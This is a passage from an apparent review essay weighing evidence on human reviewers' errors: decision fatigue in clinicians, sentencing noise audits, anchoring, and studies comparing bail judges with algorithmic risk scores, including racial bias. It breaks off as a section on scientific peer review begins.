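The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they were, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some of the breaks may have been paperwork. The nurses also used software that guides them through a caller's symptoms, which may have kept their judgements steady. More importantly, neither outcome measures whether a rating was right. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, their average urgency rating could stay the same while the noise increased. The result is also weak evidence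 about vigilance decrement, since a nurse talking to a caller is not watching for a rare signal.

### What changes over a clinic day

Nurses on another telephone helpline did become more cautious the longer they had gone without a break, according to a 2019 study by Julia Allan and colleagues. Allan also co-wrote *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 doctors in Australia and used the number of patients already seen that day as a stand-in for fatigue.

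The researchers predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients tend to ask for (antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines) and fewer of the preventive drugs that take some explaining (statins and osteoporosis medicines). Over the course of 15 patients, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 21.9% for statins and 25% for osteoporosis drugs. All three results held in a second sample, from 2000 to 2003. Opioid prescribing didn't change, and benzodiazepine prescribing fell slightly in the main sample only.

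The changes are smaller than they sound. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in about 12.1% of consultations, and an 8.7% rise in the odds would take that to about 13.0%. The biggest increase in antibiotics came between the first five patients and the next five, which is early for exhaustion to set in.

Patient mix could produce the same pattern. Suppose a practice books routine medication reviews first thing in the morning and fits in people with fevers and sore throats as they ring up. Statin prescriptions would then fall over the day and antibiotic prescriptions would rise, even if the doctor never tired. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but don't list the medical problem as an adjustment. They acknowledge that scheduling, stress and running late could all contribute.

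Lateness could explain changes in cancer screening equally well. In *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019) studied 33 American practices and found that doctors ordered breast screening for 63.7% of eligible women at 8am but only 48.7% at 11am. The rate rose to 56.2% at noon and fell to about 48% by 5pm. Within a year, 33.2% of the women seen at 8am had completed the screening, compared with 17.8% of those seen at 5pm.

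A recovery around lunchtime may come from rest, or from doctors who are running late using the break to catch up. The recovery is also fragile. Doctors' orders for bowel cancer screening also rose at noon in the raw figures, but after adjustment for patients' characteristics and other factors, the odds of an order were lower at noon than at 11am. Hsiang and colleagues add that patients with late appointments may want to get home, and that doctors may stop raising the subject after several patients have said no.

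Work by the economist David Chan on emergency departments found that doctors near the end of a shift accept fewer new patients and incur higher costs for each one they accept. Doctors want to get home too, so even one who wasn't tired might do the same as the shift ended.

The findings also conflict with each other. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two million visits to Israeli army clinics. The researchers chose antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain as outcomes because earlier research had linked such decisions to fatigue, but neither showed a consistent trend over the day. But sick leave fell from 12.4% of visits at 8am to 8.0% at 4pm. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch.

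Gutman and colleagues attribute both changes to decision fatigue, and suggest that refusing sick leave is the easier choice for a tired army doctor because it suits the army. In the Australian study, the easy choice was to give patients what they wanted. If giving and refusing can both count as signs of fatigue, almost any trend will fit that explanation. The change in sick leave may also have a simpler cause, since soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic in the morning.

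*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the tests of decision fatigue found a significant effect, far more than chance alone would produce. But confounding can also produce significant effects, and the review found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. Counting positive results can't correct these problems. The helpline study deserves more weight than most of these studies put together, because it compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day, on the same pool of callers, with the predictions fixed in advance.

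### Fatigue and workload

Decision fatigue comes from the decisions someone has already made, while workload is how much they have to deal with now. A doctor can be overloaded an hour into a shift, or tired at the end of a quiet one. The Swedish nurses took one call at a time, so their past work differed between the shifts being compared while their current task stayed much the same. An American study did roughly the reverse, comparing different current workloads after similar amounts of past work.

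Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, analysed 76,001 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. For each patient, they used the information available before a doctor took the case, such as the main complaint and vital signs, to predict how much work the patient would need. They measured a doctor's cognitive load at any moment as the total predicted work for the other patients the doctor had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. Most of the variation in this load came from the number of patients and not from how complicated they were.

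Handel and colleagues then compared each doctor with the same doctor at busier and quieter times, for patients with the same complaint and triage score, and held constant how long the doctor had been on shift. Doctors were 28% more likely to admit a patient when their load was in the highest tenth than in the lowest. They also ordered more tests when they were busier. In the busiest fifth of moments, they ordered nearly a fifth more of the common tests and about a sixth fewer of the rare ones than in the quietest fifth. The researchers interpret this as doctors replacing thought with routine testing.

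Many of the extra admissions were probably unnecessary. Patients admitted because of a doctor's high load were healthier than the average admitted patient, and about half as likely to have a triage score of "emergent". Higher load made no difference to readmissions within 30 days. But the study was too small to detect effects on deaths, so some of the added caution may have been worthwhile.

The 28% may also be an overestimate. It depends on the highest load the doctor reached during the visit, and a longer visit leaves more time for a high peak. If patients who need admission also spend longer in the department, they will tend to have higher peaks whatever the doctor does. The results on tests are more reliable because they use the load at the moment of the order.

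### Changing the work first

The argument for replacing human reviewers with machines depends partly on whether errors come from the reviewers or from their working conditions. High load is a condition that a hospital can change. Handel and colleagues simulated sending each new patient to the doctor with the lowest current load, keeping the same doctors on duty. In the simulation, admissions fell by 7% and diagnostic tests by about 18%. They present this as suggestive only, since a real department would adjust in ways the simulation leaves out.

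More staff would presumably reduce the load further, but would cost more. Breaks are harder to justify as a way of improving decisions, because the Swedish nurses' ratings barely changed after one. But Andersson and colleagues stress that fatigue can harm workers even if it leaves their decisions unchanged, which is another reason to provide breaks. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (2025) cites a survey in which 77% of British general practitioners took no rest breaks during clinic sessions.

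Handel and colleagues compared busy doctors with the same doctors at quieter times, never with a machine, so their results can't show that a machine would make better admission decisions. The rule they simulated would need software, but only to choose which doctor sees the patient. Automating the decisions is still another possible remedy, and a hospital that can't recruit doctors may have good reason to consider it.

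## Disagreement among judges and insurance underwriters

The evidence that professionals differ from one another is much stronger than the evidence that they tire. Researchers measure these differences with a noise audit, in which many professionals independently judge the same files and the researchers compare their answers. An audit doesn't require the right answers, so researchers can run one even in fields where no one can look them up.

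An audit can still show a minimum amount of error. If one judge gives 3 years and another gives 20 for the same crime, at least one of them is wrong by 8.5 years or more, whatever the right sentence is.

### Splitting the variation

Suppose two judges, Adams and Brown, each sentence the same robber and the same fraudster twice, with enough time in between to forget their first decisions. The table gives their sentences in years.

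| | Robbery | Fraud | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 10, 12 | 2, 4 | 7 |
| Brown | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Average for the case | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The noise is the spread of the sentences around each case's average. The squared distances average 10 for the robbery and 2 for the fraud, or 6 overall, and this total has three parts:

- Level noise: Adams averages one year more than the court as a whole, and Brown one year less. Squared, this contributes 1.
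- Pattern noise: if Adams were simply one year harsher on everything, the robber would get 9 years and the fraudster 5. Adams's averages are 11 and 3, so each is off by 2. The same is true of Brown's, and the contribution is 4.
- Occasion noise: each judge's two sentences for a case fall one year either side of that judge's own average, which contributes 1.

Judge Adams thinks robbery is far worse than fraud, while Judge Brown thinks the two crimes deserve the same sentence. This kind of disagreement, called pattern noise, accounts for two-thirds of the noise. Making the judges equally severe overall would remove only a sixth of it. Most audits present each file once, so they can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, which is variation in how the same person judges the same file at different times.

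### Fifty judges, twenty files

Federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont audited their own sentencing in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Fifty judges sentenced defendants using identical presentence reports, which probation officers prepare for the court. Twenty of the reports came from real cases chosen as typical of the courts' work, with names and other identifying details changed.

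In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a bank robbery, they ranged from 5 to 18 years. In both cases at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six others gave 5 years or less, so a few eccentric judges can't explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. In 12 of those, they would still have disagreed without the five harshest and five mildest sentences.

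Almost all the judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others. This variation is pattern noise, probably with some occasion noise. Experienced judges disagreed as much as newer ones.

For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country in late 1979 and asked them to sentence 16 invented offenders, each described by seven facts such as the crime, the offender's age and any criminal record. Among the 208 judges analyzed, the facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences in judges' overall severity accounted for 21%, and at least another 23% came from judges giving different weight to the same fact, above all to whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud. Together, these differences between judges explained about as much of the variation as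 the facts did. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that, in this study, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

### Paper defendants

Judges may think less carefully in an experiment than in court, because nobody will go to prison. Partridge and Eldridge took this concern seriously, partly because a few of the sentences they received were unlawful. They reasoned that carelessness should matter least where judges have plenty of experience, so they looked separately at eight familiar types of case and at the 32 judges appointed before 1969. Sentences varied about as much in these subsets as they did overall.

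They were less worried that the judges never met the defendants. A defendant who makes a bad impression in person might get a longer sentence from every judge, but this is unlikely to bring harsh and mild judges closer together. The experiment also left out variation among probation officers, who may describe similar cases differently.

This objection applies more strongly to the 1979 survey, because a real file contains far more than seven facts. Clancy and colleagues present their figures as signs of disagreement rather than precise measures of how much real sentences differ.

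Courts that assign cases at random make it possible to compare judges on real cases. Judges in the same court should receive a similar mix, so large differences in outcomes must come from the judges. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that compiles government records, covers six years of US asylum decisions up to August 2025. It found that in San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. TRAC only reports on judges with at least 100 decisions, and with that many, luck alone would rarely shift a judge's rate by more than 10 points in either direction.

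These two judges are the extremes of the court with the widest gap, and some of the difference may be due to timing. The national grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, so a judge who decided most of their cases late in the period would look stricter than one who left early. Timing alone would be unlikely to produce a 92-point gap. The comparison also depends on the court assigning cases to judges at random, a caveat given in TRAC's *Asylum Decisions Vary Widely Across Judges and Courts*. An earlier government study, GAO's *Asylum* (2016), analysed 595,795 applications and also found that outcomes varied between courts and between judges.

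Judges' average prison sentences also differed, by 24 months at the federal courthouse in Washington, according to TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*. But averages show only level noise, which is variation in judges' overall severity. Two judges could disagree about every defendant and still have the same average, so these comparisons may miss much of the disagreement that the 1974 audit found.

The claim that hot days make judges less lenient, which also rests on asylum decisions, has held up less well. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, estimated that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in the data and coding, and correcting them shrank the estimate by two-thirds. When he extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, the effect changed direction. Heyes and Saberian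 say their main results hold after their own corrections. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the replication debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute and sided with Spamann.

### Legitimate discretion

Some disagreement between judges is about what punishment is for. Clancy and colleagues asked judges for the main purpose of some of their sentences. In one case, a young first offender had followed others into an armed bank robbery in which someone was seriously hurt. Of the judges asked about him, 39% mainly wanted to deter other people and 25% to rehabilitate him. In most of the 16 cases, no purpose had majority support.

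If the law lets judges choose the purpose of a sentence, it allows at least part of the resulting spread. Kahneman disagrees, and told McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable and give identical sentences in identical cases. An audit can't settle this, because it is a disagreement about what courts should do. But discretion is easier to defend when it responds to differences between defendants, and it is hard to see why a defendant should serve ten extra years because of which judge was assigned to the case.

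Disagreement is harder to justify among insurance underwriters than among judges, since an insurer's underwriters price policies for the same company with the same aim. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit of one insurer from the book *Noise*. The median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they would expect between experts, the median answer was 10%.

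According to Insurance Thought Leadership, 48 underwriters took part in the study. The result was a gap of 55% of the average quote, as when, for example, one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. These errors don't cancel out, because the company may lose the customer with the high quote and lose money on the low one. The study covered only one company, so 55% is a poor guide to insurers in general.

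### Sentencing with dice

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. It could cause some of the noise in sentencing, if prosecutors ask for different terms in similar cases. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes the best-known experiment, in which legal professionals threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand and then sentenced a shoplifter. The dice were loaded to total 3 or 9. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that those who threw a 9 gave about eight months on average and those who threw a 3 gave about five.

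Only 52 people took part. The estimated effect was *d* = 0.80, but the data are compatible with effects from about 0.2 to 1.4. A related claim is that numbers flashed too briefly to notice also act as anchors. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two large preregistered attempts to reproduce that effect, both of which failed.

Ordinary anchoring has much better support. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals or law students. An anchor shifted awards and sentences by *d* = 0.58 compared with no anchor, and the gap between high and low anchors was 0.91. The team found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and correcting for this reduced the two figures to 0.40 and 0.62. Professionals were slightly less susceptible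 than lay people, but that difference could be chance. Legally irrelevant numbers also had an effect.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 effects from many fields, reports weak or no effects for numbers that people merely happen to see. The dice total, however, became a demand that participants had to consider. So judges probably do drift towards a number someone puts to them, but this is little reason to think that a random number they happen to see sways them. A machine's recommended sentence is also put to them, so anchoring could make judges worse at correcting the machine.

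### Remedies that keep people

The United States tried to reduce disparity with federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987 and set a narrow range for each combination of offence and criminal record. *Noise* cites an analysis in which the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback also found a modest reduction. Two of the three worked for the commission that wrote the guidelines, so this finding is more believable than a large reduction would have been.

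In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and the legal scholar Crystal Yang found that differences between judges then grew. This makes it more likely that the guidelines had caused the earlier fall. But the 17% and 11% figures again compare averages, so they don't show how much pattern noise the guidelines removed. Guidelines can also make sentences more uniform but too long.

Structured scoring is a looser remedy. Reviewers rate each feature on a fixed list separately, sometimes with agreed weights, before they reach an overall judgement. Clancy and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because judges mostly seemed to add up the facts of a case, which can also be done with a scoring sheet. Partridge and Eldridge's results are less encouraging, because they tested particular points of disagreement, such as how to treat heroin addiction, and concluded that settling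 them would do little to reduce the overall spread.

Averaging doesn't require anyone to agree on weights. If *n* people judge a case independently and the court uses their average, the squared noise falls to 1/*n* of its original size. In a large court with as much noise as Adams and Brown's, averaging the decisions of two randomly chosen judges would reduce the squared noise from 6 to 3. At the insurer, if two groups of four underwriters each averaged their quotes, the typical gap between the groups would be about 28% instead of 55%. But averaging doesn't reduce any bias the reviewers share, and four underwriters cost four times as much as one.

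Consultation is easier to arrange than a full set of independent judgements, but it may not have lasting effects. Judges in the Eastern District of New York had to consult two colleagues before sentencing. The ten in the 1974 audit had done so for at least two years, yet when they sentenced alone they disagreed as widely as the other judges. Consultation may still have improved the sentences they discussed, but the audit did not test this.

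### One model in place of many judges

A single model in every courtroom would end disagreement between judges, but how much it reduced error would depend on whose sentences it copied. Suppose the right sentences in the example are the court's averages, 8 years for the robber and 4 for the fraudster. Adams and Brown's average squared error is then 6. A model that always gave Adams's typical sentences of 11 and 3 years would reduce it only to 5, while one that learned the court's averages would reduce it to zero. But if both averages were two years too harsh, that model would be two years too harsh with every defendant.

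Language models can also be inconsistent. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly put 500 hard legal questions, drawn from real disputes, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Each model's answers to the same question sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Those models are old now, and newer ones may be more consistent. A court could check this cheaply with a noise audit, submitting the same files to the model several times and in different wordings.

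Large disagreement between professionals is one of the best-replicated findings about human reviewers. When a case has one right answer, such disagreement means many of them are wrong. That doesn't by itself favour removing them, because a noise audit can't show whether a machine would be wrong less often. To find out, researchers need to compare both against some standard of accuracy, as they have tried to do for bail decisions.

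## Bail judges compared with statistical predictions

Bail decisions are easier to mark as right or wrong than sentencing decisions. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by guessing whether the defendant would come back to court. If the judge releases the defendant, the court soon finds out whether they come back. This has allowed researchers to compare judges with software on the same kind of case.

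### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with a formula's, such as forecasts of which prisoners would break parole. The experts worked from a file or an interview, while the formula added up a few recorded facts with fixed weights. The two did about equally well in roughly half the studies, and the formula was more accurate in nearly all the others.

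William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts clearly beat the formulas in 6% to 16%. Around half had no clear winner. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13% advantage for formulas in the most rigorous studies of mental health practitioners.

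So the formula's typical advantage is modest, though a tie also favours it somewhat because it costs almost nothing to run. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This counts against the argument that human reviewers should be kept because they notice things a form leaves out.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 758,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released almost three-quarters of them, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. The algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the previous ones.

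New York is a good place to compare judges with statistical predictions because the judge's task there is narrow. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges there base release on whether the defendant would fail to appear. Elsewhere, a judge who forecasts well could still look like a bad forecaster if they also based decisions on a wish to punish or deter. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, calls this the omitted payoff problem.

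A harder problem is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, there is no outcome to check the algorithm against. Lenders also face this selective-labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a small-loans company that knew which borrowers had repaid but not which rejected applicants would have. Assuming that jailed defendants would behave like released ones with the same record could make the algorithm look better than it is, because the judge may have seen something the record lacks, such as a gang tattoo.

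Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Here is how it works, with invented numbers:

1. The court assigns cases at random, so a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants.
2. Out of 100 defendants each, the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court.
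3. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. The records show that 5 of those 10 missed court.
4. That leaves 80 released defendants, of whom 9 missed court, against the strict judge's 12.

Every outcome in this comparison is on record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the real data, strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest.

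The method can only simulate jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate releasing people whom even those judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about how those people would behave, and they tried several. In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without raising crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, so the 24.7% reduction is less dramatic than it sounds.

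The judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. Other errors came from inconsistency. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than they did at reducing crime because it applied their tendencies, including the bad ones, the same way every time.

No court ran the simulated policy. The 24.7% gain comes from replacing every judge with the algorithm, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if judges received the prediction and could ignore it. The estimate also depends on defendants behaving as before under the new system. The gains remained when the researchers checked whether judges might be pursuing other legitimate aims, such as keeping defendants in work, but they could only check aims they thought of.

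In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occur would improve results. The effect of letting it make all the decisions is less clear, and depends on how much one minds jailing people compared with missed court dates.

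### Can amateurs match a risk score?

Most scores that American courts use are much simpler than Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm. One of the best known is COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts reoffending. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online workers seven facts about real defendants from Florida and asked who would reoffend within two years. The workers' majority answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. *Psychological AI* and other later works repeat the claim that COMPAS cannot beat poorly paid online workers.

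Zhiyuan "Jerry" Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But those conditions helped the humans, who learned after each answer whether they had been right. A bail judge may wait months to find out, or never find out. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, the algorithms outperformed the humans by an especially large margin. Algorithms also did better on three other datasets, and when both they and the humans received more information about each defendant.

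Even so, amateurs nearly match the scores partly because the scores are mediocre. A common measure of a score is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random defendant who goes on to offend or miss court as riskier than a random one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. A review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six scores used before trial.

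### What judges do with a score

Jennifer Doleac, who used the example of hungry judges to defend algorithms in a 2017 essay, later studied what happened when judges were given one. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response but systematically departed from the recommendations, and that neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

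Some of those departures may not be errors. For instance, the defendant's age predicted when judges would depart from the advice, and youth is both a risk factor for reoffending and a traditional reason for mercy. In a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call tentative, strictly following the recommendations led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's view of the purpose of sentencing.

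Bail decisions give a cleaner test because the law restricts judges to a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored every defendant and recommended release for about 84% of them. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

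Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the judge's results with those of releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. The comparison therefore penalized judges for choosing the wrong people to release, but not for being more lenient than the algorithm. The algorithm might release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers again had to estimate missing outcomes. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then did the same for defendants below each of a series of risk scores.

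About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

The lottery result has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The estimates also depend on extending the line. With no assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But several other ways of estimating that behavior gave results similar to those from extending the line, and the abstract of the journal version by Angelova and colleagues still gives the 90% figure.

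The other 10%, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for apparently similar defendants, but they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

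A court couldn't keep the six best judges and replace the rest, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably. It might learn more from how the better judges work. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges were less likely to set money bail and more likely to require things like addiction treatment.

Some of the error also comes from the bail system itself. The study counts defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained, so release depends partly on who has money as well as on the judge's forecast. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. A court could change this system without replacing the judges.

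Judges also respond to pressures besides risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election are more likely to follow advice to detain. They return to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changes little. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases in Kentucky. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations had an effect even when the predictions stayed the same. A recommendation may protect a judge from blame if a release goes wrong.

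### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies described so far had to reconstruct a fair comparison from court records, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, created one through random assignment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a promise to return to court. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history.

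Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in errors without knowing how every arrestee would have behaved if released without bail. Suppose the judge requires bail in a share *b* of cases, and a share *m* of all cases end in release without bail followed by misconduct. Let *p* be the share of all arrestees who would commit misconduct if released without bail.

- The judge wrongly releases *m*.
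- The judge rightly requires bail from the remaining would-be offenders, *p* − *m*, and so wrongly requires it from *b* − (*p* − *m*).
- Total errors are the sum of the two, 2*m* + *b* − *p*.

Nobody can observe *p*, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves on average, so subtracting one half from the other cancels it. If the score led the judge to require bail in 10 more cases per 1,000 and this prevented 5 cases of misconduct, total errors would stay the same.

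In the trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge didn't see it and about 75% when the judge did. But the share of arrestees who had to post bail barely changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it). An earlier analysis led by Kosuke Imai, a member of the team, had also found no benefit.

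Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated how the score would have done on its own. They could only calculate upper and lower limits, because there is no outcome for people the score would have released but the judge didn't. Using the score alone would have led to much more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, and to more errors overall on new violent crime. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the score, was also harsher than the judge. But it is an old model, and one prompt is a poor test of what a current system could do.

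This result does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that software beat most judges, because the two comparisons measure different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranks people by risk. The Wisconsin team tested a score together with its cut-off, which was strict. The recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Only about 5% of arrestees went on to commit a new violent crime. At that cut-off, even a perfect ranking would lead to unnecessary bail in close to 31 of every 100 cases, counting only violent crime. So the score may rank people reasonably well and still recommend too much bail, which a county could fix by moving the cut-off.

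How harmful the strictness is depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the score if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. If a violent crime is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail, the trial doesn't clearly show whether the judge or the score is better.

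The team used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final results may differ. Larger collections of evidence don't show a big benefit either. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most, and see little sign that judges rely on them too much.

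### Racial bias in judges and in algorithms

A judge could forecast well on average and still treat Black and white defendants unequally. Raw release rates can't show whether this happens, because the two groups may differ in their risk of misconduct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used New York's random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk in each group, including the people whom judges had jailed. They could then compare how often judges released Black and white defendants who posed the same risk.

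They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to this kind of unequal treatment. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

The same three economists found a similar problem in an algorithm trained on the same city's records, with race left out. They estimated that it recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That difference made up 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. The 77% and the judges' two-thirds are shares of different gaps, so they don't show that the algorithm was worse than the judges. But they are evidence against the idea that replacing judges with an algorithm, or leaving race out of its training data, removes the bias.

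Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could deliver their simulated gains while reducing racial disparities. This is possible because designers can choose how an algorithm treats different groups, but someone has to make that choice and check the result.

Standards of fairness can conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a score flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 8 of them wrongly. The score is equally reliable for both groups by these two measures, but it wrongly flags 40% of the people who would not reoffend in the first group (20 of 50) and only 10% in the second (8 of 80). No imperfect score can equalise all three measures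 while the rates of reoffending differ. Judges face the same conflict, but it is easier to see and measure with an algorithm.

Recorded reoffending also depends on where police make arrests. If they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier both in the predictions of a model trained on arrests and in the arrest data researchers use to check it. Policing affects missed court dates less, which is another reason to trust the New York results more than results based on rearrest.

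### Which premises the bail evidence supports

Bail provides some of the stronger evidence for removing human reviewers. There is good evidence that judges often misjudge risk and that an algorithm can rank defendants better from a few recorded facts. There is also evidence from one city that most judges who override a score do more harm than good, a premise of the removal argument that studies of unaided judges can't establish. The evidence that the judges themselves cause the errors is weaker, because money bail and five-minute hearings may also contribute. The Wisconsin trial suggests that a score that ranks people well in one place may be used with a bad cut-off in another.

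These studies were possible because courts make the same narrow prediction thousands of times and later record whether it came true. Few other judgements can be checked this way. A family court that awards custody to one parent never learns how the child would have fared with the other, and its files record no later event that shows whether the decision was right.

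## Peer review of scientific papers

In peer review, journals and scientific conferences send a paper to other researchers in the field (referees), who comment on it and usually recommend acceptance or rejection. An editor or a committee then decides whether to publish it. Journals and conferences can't look up the right answer afterwards either.

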